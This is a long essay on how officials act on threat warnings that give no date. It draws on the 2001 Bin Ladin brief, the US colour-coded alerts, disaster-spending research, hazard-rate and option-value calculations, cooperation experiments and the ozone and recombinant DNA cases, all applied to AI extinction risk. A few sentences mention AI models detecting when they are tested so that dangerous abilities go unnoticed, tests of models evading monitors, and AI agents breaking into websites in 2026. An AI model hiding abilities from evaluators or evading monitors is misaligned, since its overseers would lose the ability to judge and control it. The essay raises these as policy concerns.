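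Dahl's comparison probably makes general warnings look less useful than they are. Researchers can count the plots that police stop after a tip, because those lead to arrests and a trial, but they may never learn about a terrorist who gave up because the target had good locks and guards.

### The brief of August 2001

On 6 August 2001, President George W. Bush received an intelligence brief titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It reported that the al-Qaeda leader had wanted to attack inside the country since 1997, that there was suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, and that the FBI had about 70 related investigations. It gave no date, target or names of attackers. Al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington 36 days later and killed nearly 3,000 people.

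Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he had understood the brief as historical. The commission found no sign that he and his top advisers discussed the threat of an al-Qaeda attack inside the United States again before 11 September. The brief was the 36th item on Bin Ladin or al-Qaeda he had received that year.

From the public record, Davis concludes that intelligence officers gave a strategic warning and that many responsible officials received and believed it. But the government did not take measures that matched the warning. Studies had already recommended tougher checks on air passengers, closer cooperation between agencies and stricter enforcement of immigration law. None of these measures depended on having a date, but they would have cost money, inconvenienced travellers and upset powerful interests.

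A date would have made some precautions much easier to take. If Bush had known that the attack would come on 11 September, he could have grounded every aircraft for a day. Without a date, he would have had to improve security at every airport and maintain it for years.

Davis thinks leaders commit more fully to a warning when they have reached its conclusion themselves, so he wants officials to help choose which threats analysts study. Andy Burnham's reliance on a letter from the government's own institute partly fits this idea, though he had also just seen a ministry attacked.

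### What the colour-coded alert told people

After the 2001 attacks, American officials issued a series of vague warnings that frustrated the public. *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (Bush, 2002) replaced them with a standard five-colour scale. Each level added measures for federal agencies to consider.

| Level | Stated risk of attack | One of the suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Train staff |
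| Blue | General | Check communications with emergency command posts |
| Yellow | Significant | Increase surveillance of critical locations |
| Orange | High | Take extra precautions at public events, or consider cancelling them |
| Red | Severe | Close public and government buildings |

Bush's directive on color-coded terrorism alerts did not give a probability or time period for any alert level. Because "risk" covered both the chance of an attack and its gravity, orange could mean a likely minor attack or an unlikely severe one. The system was binding on the federal executive branch but voluntary for states, cities and companies, and the directive listed no steps for ordinary people.

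*Color Bind* (2007), by the political scientists Jacob Shapiro and Dara Kay Cohen, explains why the US color-coded terrorism alert system failed. From 2002 to mid-2007, the national level never fell below yellow, and officials raised it to orange eight times. In polls from 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current level and 57% found the system useful, but only 9% had changed their daily routine because of it.

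Between 60% and 80% of state and local organisations wanted to know more about the type, place and time of a possible attack. An alert in May 2003 listed nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, railways, bridges and banks among the possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but did much less during later ones.

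Shapiro and Cohen use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, to explain the decline:

*P*(attack given an alert) = *P*(alert given an attack) × *P*(attack) / *P*(alert)

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack in any month. The government issues an alert before 80% of attacks, but also in 10% of months without an attack. It therefore issues alerts in 10.7% of months (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1), and the chance of an attack in those months is about 7.5%. If people come to believe that the government issues false alerts twice as often, they will put that chance at only 3.9%. Each alert without an attack or an arrest therefore makes people take the next one less seriously, even if the alert scared the attackers away.

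The number of possible targets matters even more. If an attack is equally likely to hit any of 1,000 sites, the 7.5% chance falls to about 1 in 13,000 for each site. Guards who were certain to stop the attack would then save a company that could lose $100 million about $7,500 on average. If they cost $50,000, they would not be worth hiring. If the government narrowed the list to ten sites, the average saving would rise to about $750,000, and the guards would be worth hiring.

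Human extinction would affect everyone, so narrowing the list of targets would not make a warning about it more useful. But the first part of the calculation still applies, because officials who think AI experts raise too many false alarms will learn little from another warning.

Suspicion of political motives made the trust problem worse. By August 2004, 40% of Americans thought officials raised the alert level at least partly for political reasons. After the London bombings of July 2005, the US government raised the level for public transport while admitting that it had no specific, credible information about an attack in the United States. It lowered the level a month later because it knew of no specific threats.

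Lowering the national alert level below yellow was politically dangerous, even in quiet periods. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* explains that an unexpected attack after such a change would have given politicians' opponents a powerful argument against them. In 2009 a government task force found indifference to the alert system at best and a "disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst (Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009)).

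The system did have one lasting benefit. Shapiro and Cohen found that federal, state and local emergency plans gradually came to use the same language.

### Alerts that expire

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) abandoned its colour-coded terrorism alerts in April 2011. Its secretary, Janet Napolitano, said the colours had "faded in utility", the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported. Under the new system, every alert has an end date, according to DHS's *NTAS Process* (2011), and continues past it only if officials decide to extend it. *NTAS National Terrorist Advisory System*, a page on the website of the village of Bensenville, Illinois, explains that the aim was to avoid a constant blanket warning.

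An "imminent" alert is for a specific attack that is about to happen, while an "elevated" alert is for a credible threat whose time and place may still be unclear. An alert's end date is therefore a deadline for officials to review the warning, not a forecast of when the danger will pass.

The new system had the opposite fault. More than four years after its launch, DHS had never issued an alert, because it judged that no threat had met the standard. Officials had tried to get away from vague warnings but found they still needed a way to give them, so the department added "bulletins" about general trends, which DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* describes.

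Even with a bulletin system, the public can go without a warning. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, DHS warned police forces about lone attackers and cyberattacks. By 2 March it had issued no public warning through the alert system, and its last bulletin had expired the previous September, according to Newsmax's *Cities Heighten Security Protocols Amid Internal DHS Alert* (2026). The alert website was not being actively managed because government funding had lapsed. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) argues that the lapse was not a good enough excuse.

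### What voters reward

Officials have to spend money on a precaution now, and its benefit is a harm that does not happen. Suppose a precaution halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Over a five-year term, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 95.1% to 97.5%. Voters see the spending every term, but the precaution prevents a disaster in only about one term in 41, and even then they see only five ordinary years.

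*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides the best-known evidence on how voters respond to federal disaster spending. It compares spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Roughly $27,000 of relief won one extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes.

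Healy and Malhotra nevertheless estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in total. These are averages, so an additional dollar might have prevented less. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent nearly 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness, an average of $3.05 billion a year compared with $195 million.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward preparedness projects, even those that began and ended within one presidential term. This is evidence against the idea that voters ignore preparedness because its benefits arrive too late. Voters did reward relief payments to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. They may be rewarding politicians who give them money, although Healy and Malhotra could not test the effect of news coverage.

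A politician who requires safety tests for AI models can expect to gain few votes, because voters receive no money from the tests. AI rules have one political advantage over flood defences, because companies pay most of the cost. But companies can also lobby against the rules, as several did against California's first AI safety bill.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that those who had lived through a disaster were not consistently more willing to spend on preparedness. Information about costs and results had more effect. In one experiment, support for a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage depended on whether it cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. In a second experiment, support depended on how well prevention worked. Officials could therefore win support by showing that a precaution is good value, but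 nobody can yet give comparable figures for preventing a loss of control over AI.

Announcing a vague threat is much easier for a politician than preparing for it. If an attack comes, the politician can point to the warning. Shapiro and Cohen report that Bush's approval rating even rose by about 3% on average after his government raised the terrorism alert level.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an *evidence dilemma* facing officials. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Officials who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

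Officials who act early risk writing rules that become outdated. Several AI rules identify dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now get large improvements by letting a finished model use more computation while it works on an answer. A threshold that counts only training computation could therefore miss some dangerous models, and a legislature might take years to correct it.

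Waiting may not produce the missing evidence. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Terrorists choose a time and place that a spy might discover, but nobody has chosen a date for people to lose control of AI, so there may be no plan to uncover. Better tests can show how close the danger is, but officials who wait for a warning as specific as an intercepted order to attack may never receive one.

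Many officials also feel unready to judge the evidence they have. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected local officials in each of 2022 and 2023. Across both surveys, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their job, while 30% felt adequately informed. Most (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to have to make AI policy in the next few years, which gave them little reason to learn more.

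The officials wanted rules despite this uncertainty. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Hatz and colleagues surveyed county, city and township officials, who do not regulate the leading AI companies, and the answers are more than three years old. Still, they suggest that officials can come to support a precaution in principle well before they feel able to design one.

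### The case for the officials

Officials have a good reason not to act on every warning. They receive far more than they can afford to act on, and most of the dangers will not occur while they are in office. If 40 credible warnings each called for £5 billion a year in precautions, the total would be £200 billion, more than Britain spends on education. Specific warnings can be overwhelming too. Israel issued 578 specific terrorism warnings in 2005, about 1.6 a day.

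The choice looks easier in hindsight because we now know which threat in the August 2001 brief mattered. Bush had to weigh that threat against everything else he was dealing with. Davis accepts that budgets are limited, and thinks the purpose of strategic warning is to help officials decide which of many plausible threats deserve serious preparation.

This defence works better for a warning that nobody had time to consider than for the warnings about AI. Rishi Sunak read the extinction statement aloud in 2023, and Burnham discussed the danger with the heads of two leading companies in 2026. Both had already singled out AI from other threats, but they still had to decide how much to spend on unproven precautions.

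## When is it reasonable to wait?

A government can reasonably delay a precaution if it expects to learn something useful in time to act on it, or if the precaution will soon become much cheaper. The lack of a date is a poor reason to wait on its own, because a rough probability per year is enough to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it should prevent. For AI, though, experts' estimates of that probability can differ by a factor of a hundred. Laboratory experiments also suggest that groups cooperate badly when they don't know how much precaution is enough, and somewhat better when they are unsure only about how long they have.

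### From a ten-year forecast to a yearly risk

Let *λ* be the hazard rate, the chance of harm in the next short period, and suppose that it is constant. Divide *t* years into *n* short periods, each with a chance *λt*/*n* of harm. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *λt*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches exp(−*λt*) as the periods get shorter. The chance of harm within *t* years is therefore

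*P* = 1 − exp(−*λt*)

The bottom of Evan Hubinger's range for extinction is a 10% chance within ten years. If the yearly rate is constant, it is *λ* = −ln(0.9)/10, or about 1.05%. If a government starts work today on a precaution that takes five years to build, there is about a 5% chance that it will come too late. The average wait for the harm is 1/*λ*, or 95 years, so a forecaster who gave only an average date would make the danger sound far too remote.

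The same rate helps to decide whether a precaution is worth its price. If the harm would cost *L*, and a precaution costing *c* a year removes a share *s* of the risk, it is worth paying for when

*λ* × *L* × *s* > *c*

Suppose a disaster would cost £1 trillion and has about a 1.05% chance of happening each year. A precaution that removes a tenth of that risk is worth up to about £1.05 billion a year. This calculation doesn't require knowing when the disaster will happen, and if the annual risk is constant, the answer is the same every year. A government therefore gains nothing by waiting if the precaution is worth buying now. If it is too expensive now, the government has no reason to plan on buying it later.

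An undated warning doesn't give *λ* either. An official can still work out the minimum rate at which the precaution is worth its cost, *c*/(*Ls*). If the precaution in the example costs £100 million a year, that minimum is 0.1% a year, or about 1% over ten years. The official then doesn't need to choose between forecasts of 2% and 20%, because either would justify the precaution.

### When the rate or the price changes

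If AI outpaces its safeguards, the hazard rate will rise. Suppose it rises linearly from zero, and the chance of harm over ten years is still 10%. The chance of harm in the first five years is then only 2.6%, so a five-year project that starts today is less likely to finish too late than it would be with a constant rate. But if the government delays the start by five years, the chance of finishing too late rises to 10%. The delay adds 7.4 percentage points, compared with 4.9 if the rate is constant.

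A rising rate can justify delaying a precaution that a government can introduce quickly. If the precaution in the example costs £1 billion a year, it becomes worthwhile when the rate passes 1% a year, nearly five years from now. If it takes five years to set up, the government has to start today to have it ready by then. Cryptographers use a similar comparison, called Mosca's inequality, to decide when to replace codes that a quantum computer could break. Nobody can observe the rise in the rate directly, so officials have to rely on signs of it, such as the results of capability tests.

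A falling price is another reason to wait. Suppose a safety system that would remove the same tenth of the risk costs £6 billion to build, and the price drops by a quarter each year. Waiting one year saves £1.5 billion, which is more than the £1.05 billion expected loss from the delay. Waiting a second year saves £1.13 billion, which is still slightly more than the expected loss. A third year would save only £0.84 billion, so the government should build after two years, having run a 2% risk that the harm came first. Technical research on AI safety may well get cheaper as AI systems become able to do more of it, but it is less obvious that laws and treaties will.

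The loss is the hardest number to defend. At an invented £2 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of £16,000 trillion. A precaution that removed one-millionth of the extinction risk would then be worth about £170 million a year, but nobody can tell whether a policy removes one-millionth of the risk or none of it. Counting all the people who might otherwise be born later makes the loss so large that almost any precaution seems worthwhile. The loss figure matters less when a government with a fixed budget is choosing between precautions against the same harm, because *L* is the same for all of them and the government can rank them by how much risk each removes per pound.

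### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the standard argument for keeping choices open in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered irreversible projects, such as building on wild land, and concluded that good policy will generally restrict them somewhat when their environmental costs are uncertain.

A later restatement by Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, uses one piece of land and two periods. The owner can preserve or develop the land in each period, but development is permanent. At the start of the second period the owner learns what each choice is worth. With invented numbers:

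- Developing now earns £10 million in the first period and £100 million in the second.
- Preserving the land earns nothing in the first period. In the second, the preserved land turns out to be worth either £160 million or £20 million, with equal chances.

The preserved land is worth £90 million on average, less than the £100 million from development. An owner who looks only at averages therefore develops at once and earns £110 million. But an owner who waits can preserve the land if it turns out to be worth £160 million and develop it otherwise, which earns £130 million on average. If *A* and *B* are the second-period values of preserving and developing, the *option value* of waiting is

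*E*[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(*E*[*A*], *E*[*B*])

where *E* means the average. Here it is 130 − 100, or £30 million, and it can never be negative.

Fisher emphasises that waiting has this value only if the owner learns something and can still choose afterwards. An owner who waits and learns nothing earns £100 million, and one who has promised to preserve the land forever earns £90 million, so both would have earned more by developing at once. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay can also be worthwhile if the action can be done better later, but that it sometimes means missing the chance to act.

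An official who wants to wait for more evidence about AI should be able to name the evidence, say roughly when it will arrive, and explain what the government could still do by then. Waiting for a new test of whether models can evade their monitors might meet this standard, but waiting for proof that AI is improving itself might not, because the proof could come too late.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

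People on both sides of the argument about AI can appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping choices open. A company can't take back a model's weights once it publishes them, which is a reason to delay release. But a government may also be unable to undo a rule, or the spending it forces on companies. The OECD makes this point about equipment that has only one use, and fishing boats are the usual example.

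Pommeret and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, explain that policies which are hard to reverse favour weaker or later action on pollution, while permanent environmental damage favours stronger or earlier action. The balance depends on which mistake would be harder to correct.

For AI, this favours starting with rules that a government can easily withdraw. Joe Biden's reporting duty for AI developers can hardly have locked the United States into a bad policy, because his successor soon cancelled it. A long ban on advanced AI would be harder to undo, because researchers might emigrate and patients would not get back the years they had waited for a treatment. Extinction could not be undone at all, but its probability still matters, because a small chance of permanent harm has to be weighed against the near-certain harm of a strict rule.

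Whether waiting is reasonable also depends on who is waiting. A company that delays releasing a model can still release it later, but while a government delays regulation, companies may do things that no later law can reverse.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies these ideas to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster arrives at a constant hazard rate, and some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back.

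Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is dangerous, but each year without a disaster makes it slightly less likely that it is. In the main example, the chance that it is dangerous starts at 20%. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the example also includes lesser disasters. If the technology is dangerous, the hazard rate is 5% a year. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

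A sector should switch when

extra output this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *D*

where *μ* is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the hazard rate if it is, *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck, and *D* is the present value of everything a stuck sector would lose. This has the same form as the earlier condition for buying a precaution. At the start, *μ* × *λ* is 1% a year, very close to the rate behind a 10% chance in ten years.

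Acemoglu and Lensman set *η* at one half and let the yearly damage range from one to five times a sector's output with the new technology. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. At 3.8%, it takes almost 60. The faster-improving technology spreads more slowly because the damage grows with its abilities, and because a few years' delay matters little next to its long-term benefits. By their formula, the first sectors should still switch to it sooner, after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower-improving one.

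In the model, companies switch sooner than this because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct the difference with a separate tax for each sector, if it knew enough about the damage in each. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

The model gives a clear reason to adopt gradually even without a date for the disaster, but the 40- and 60-year figures depend heavily on its assumptions. It assumes the two technologies start out equally good, so switching early gains little. If damage is small compared with the benefits, faster improvement makes the best adoption path faster instead of slower. The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if people discover problems mainly through use, trying it in a few sectors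 first could be worth the risk.

A bigger problem with applying the model to AI is that it assumes a constant hazard rate. Twenty years without a disaster are good evidence about a technology whose danger stays the same, but much weaker evidence about next year's AI system if it can do things no earlier system could. The model also treats damage as lost output, which suits cyberattacks and disinformation better than extinction. And it concerns how fast businesses should adopt AI, whereas a loss of control might begin inside the laboratory that builds the system.

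### Groups that don't know how much is enough

Governments also have to consider what others will do, and so do AI companies that will slow down only if their competitors do too. Economists study this problem with games in which a group must pay enough into a common pot to prevent a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, used such a game to represent climate negotiations.

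Five hundred students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany took part in an experiment in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. The others knew only a range centred on 150, in which every number was equally likely, and a computer picked the number after they had bought their chips. Before buying, students made pledges that they were free to break.

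| Chips needed | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, as the theory had predicted. In a group about to buy enough chips to be completely safe, a member who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95, the price minus the €0.05 the chip would have paid back. If the range is 10 chips wide, the missing chip adds a one-in-ten chance of losing €15, an average loss of €1.50, so it is better to buy the chip. If the range is 20 chips wide, the average loss is only €0.75, so the member gains by not buying it. The saving equals the average loss when the range is 15.8 chips wide (15 divided by 0.95).

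Uncertainty about the size of the loss is less of a problem. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier experiment by the same two economists, found that it did not affect cooperation. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* tested the conditions closest to an undated warning. Every group succeeded when the players knew how much they had to pay. Groups did worse when they knew only the probabilities of the possible amounts, and particularly badly when they didn't know the probabilities either.

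A more precise warning can help a group recover from a bad start, but only if it is very precise. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave 240 people in Australia $40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, each person could pay $0, $2 or $4 into their group's fund. If the fund ended up too small, they lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups knew they needed $120, while the others knew only that the amount was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned a narrower range.

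The table gives the share of groups that paid at least $120, the average amount needed in every version.

| What the group knew | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 70% |

The last group of players clearly paid more after the warning than players who received no warning, but the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance because there were only ten groups in each version. Even with the narrowest range, only 20% of groups paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

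Nobody can say to within 10% how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it, or how much safety work would prevent that. If governments behave like these students, somewhat better evidence may not be enough to make them cooperate. Governments have tools the students lacked, though, including inspections and penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to enforce cooperation on protecting the ozone layer.

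### Groups that don't know when time runs out

In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) varied what players knew about how long a game would last. Groups of six students in Brussels had to collect 120 units of money. Each student started with 40 units and could pay in 0, 2 or 4 each round. If the group fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose what they had left. Every version of the game lasted ten rounds on average.

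| Version | When the game ended | Number of groups | Payment per round needed to be safe at the earliest possible end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | After round 10 | 12 | 12 units |
| Low uncertainty | From round 8, a one-in-three chance after each round | 14 | 15 units |
| High uncertainty | From round 6, a one-in-five chance after each round | 15 | 20 units |

Students who did not know when the game would end paid earlier, and the greater the uncertainty, the more they paid in the first five rounds. More than 65% of groups succeeded when the end was known, and about as many did when uncertainty was low. Fewer succeeded when uncertainty was high, even though those groups had paid the most early on. To be safe by round 6, a group had to pay 20 of a possible 24 units each round, so its members could hold back very little. A group that paced itself to finish in round 10 had a 59% chance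 of the game ending first.

Uncertainty about time also led more students to pay well above or below a fair share. In the successful groups, students tended to pay more after others had paid more. This tendency can help a group that starts well, but it can also spread a refusal to pay.

The two kinds of uncertainty probably have different effects because they change what a player gains by holding back. When nobody knows how much is enough, any payment may be unnecessary or may still leave the group short, so a player can hope to do without it. When the target is known but the deadline is not, the group can see exactly how much is missing, and putting off a payment risks losing everything. A known deadline removes that risk. In Abou Chakra and Traulsen's computer simulations (*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*), players put off their payments for as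 long as they could.

These results suggest that a missing date need not cause delay. But the students in Brussels knew that 120 units would save them, while governments worried about AI don't know how much protection they need or when they will need it. The early payments in Brussels may therefore be a poor guide to what governments will do. Agreeing on what counts as adequate protection, such as a set of tests that every model must pass, might then help cooperation more than agreeing on a date.

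### The dispute over extinction probabilities

All of these calculations need a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has one reliable enough to use. They see three ways to justify a forecast to a sceptic, and think each fails for human extinction from AI.

- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers. There are no past cases of extinction by AI or of anything close to it.
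- **Theory.** Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur. No theory of this kind covers technological progress and how people will govern it.
- **Judgement.** A forecaster can ask people to trust a number because of a good record on other questions. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction.

They support the argument with a forecasting tournament from late 2022, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. If the annual risk is constant, the medians imply about 0.04% and 0.005% a year, compared with 1.05% for a 10% chance in ten years. The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest, and the spending a government could justify would differ by the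 same factor. Months of argument changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

Track records can't show which forecaster to believe about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it exactly, but the second never gives a figure below 1%, and so could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If forecasts are scored by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion forecasts to establish that the first forecaster was better.

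They also object on political grounds. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and they don't think a guess is good enough. They worry that officials who multiply a guess by an enormous loss will accept drastic measures, as in Pascal's wager, where even a tiny chance of infinite reward is supposed to settle how to live. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Although they strongly disagree with the 2023 extinction statement, which gave no timeline, they praise it for being blunt and for not being presented as a measurement.

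Some critics reply that a probability based on judgement is still useful. According to a summary of *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities for rare and distant events can help with policy, let people track who predicts AI progress well, and be used alongside scenarios. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability is a degree of belief and can apply to something that has never happened. That criticism is partly mistaken, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept such probabilities in principle and object to the lack of evidence behind estimates of AI risk.

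A reader commenting on the essay raises a harder problem by asking how its writers can be confident, when the risk is so uncertain, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to make extinction more probable. They reply that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a political view, and someone who thinks companies are imposing a risk on everyone else could place the burden on the companies.

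Another reader doubts that the published forecasts are the right numbers to use, because deciding whether to take a precaution requires an estimate of the risk *without* it. A forecaster may give a low figure for extinction because they expect governments to act, just as someone might give a low chance of an asteroid impact because they expect a mission to deflect it. Cancelling the mission because of that low forecast would be a mistake. It is also unclear what "no precautions" would mean for AI, since companies make their products more controllable partly because customers want that.

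Part of the disagreement has little to do with AI itself. Mark Fisher and John Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces disputes about whether AI will transform society to different beliefs about history and how technology develops. If this is right, more technical evidence may bring the estimates only slightly closer together.

The two sides disagree less about cheap precautions than about expensive ones. A government can calculate the lowest risk at which a measure would be worth its cost and check whether most of the estimates are above it. Incident reporting and independent testing may well meet that standard, and they would also be useful against ordinary failures. Stopping AI development for years costs far more, so the case for it depends much more on whether the risk is nearer 0.4% or 10%, and on how much of that risk a halt would remove.

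The evidence has also changed since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024. The break-ins of summer 2026 gave forecasters some real failures of control to count, and the international body proposed in October to record such failures would give them more. Those records could support forecasts of similar incidents. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroid impacts happen from how often small ones do because they know how size and frequency are related, but nobody knows of such a relation between an AI agent that breaks into a website and one that permanently escapes human control.

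## How were earlier hazards without a date handled?

People took precautions between ten months and several decades after earlier undated warnings. Biologists stopped some of their own genetic experiments within a year of the first warning, while Britain took 33 years to regulate asbestos factories and a century to ban asbestos completely. The quickest responses came from people who controlled the danger themselves or could cheaply give up a product. In California, residents waited years for an earthquake and an eruption that did not come. Counting only the warnings that proved right would make every delay look foolish, so such cases belong in the record too.

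### Ozone

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The Science History Institute's *Mario Molina* explains that a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, and the next reaction frees the chlorine to break down another.

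Molina and Rowland did not say when CFCs would damage the ozone layer, but they estimated that the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. The damage would therefore continue long after factories stopped making CFCs, and a government that waited until it could measure the damage would have to live with it for decades.

CFC manufacturers resisted the theory that their products destroy ozone. OpenMind's *Whatever Happened to… the Ozone Layer Hole?* (2020) quotes a senior DuPont chemist who called it "utter nonsense". Companies that only used CFCs had less to lose, and in June 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would remove them from its sprays. Butane and similar gases could replace CFCs, often for less money, and deodorant was also sold as a stick. Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018) calls Sweden's ban of January 1978 the first by any country.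 The United States banned most CFC sprays later that year. According to Western Oregon University's *International Agreements on CFC Usage*, there was no experimental sign of ozone loss at the time, so these governments acted on a prediction alone.

Refrigeration, air conditioning and the cleaning of electronics took much longer to give up CFCs, because they had no cheap replacement. DuPont largely stopped looking for one around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, according to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013). They agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

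Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. Many people still credit the treaty to the hole, which alarmed the public after British scientists reported it in May 1985. Firm evidence that chlorine had caused it arrived just after the signing, and probably did more to turn the promised cut into a complete phase-out. The treaty also reduced a danger to the climate. Ravishankara, Velders and colleagues (2021) recall a 1975 warning that unchecked CFCs would rival carbon dioxide as a cause of climate change.

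### Recombinant DNA

In the summer of 1973, about 140 molecular biologists at a private meeting in New Hampshire heard about a technique for joining DNA from different organisms. Time's *Doomsday* reports that they voted to voice their concern in a public letter to *Science* and to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The letter, published that September, gave no date for any harm.

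In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and putting DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. They wanted the moratorium to last until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Berg had already postponed an experiment of his own. Scientists seem to have kept to the voluntary moratorium.

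In February 1975, scientists replaced the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments with rules at a four-day conference in Asilomar, California. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the moratorium, was among those who objected to restrictions at the conference.

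The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, issued the guidelines in July 1976. They required riskier experiments to use more secure labs, or bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the lab. The guidelines bound anyone who took NIH money but not private companies. Congress debated a wider law but did not pass one.

The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the scientists' response "remarkably swift", but they had unusual advantages. The people who gave the warning ran the laboratories, one agency could enforce the rules by withholding grants, and complying delayed scientists' work without ending their careers. Little money depended on the technique yet. Stanford applied for a patent on it only in November 1974, and Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded Genentech in 1976.

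The feared epidemics never came, and NIH began substantially relaxing its rules in 1979. The precautions may have prevented accidents, but the good safety record continued after NIH relaxed them, which suggests the danger was smaller than the biologists had feared.

### Asbestos

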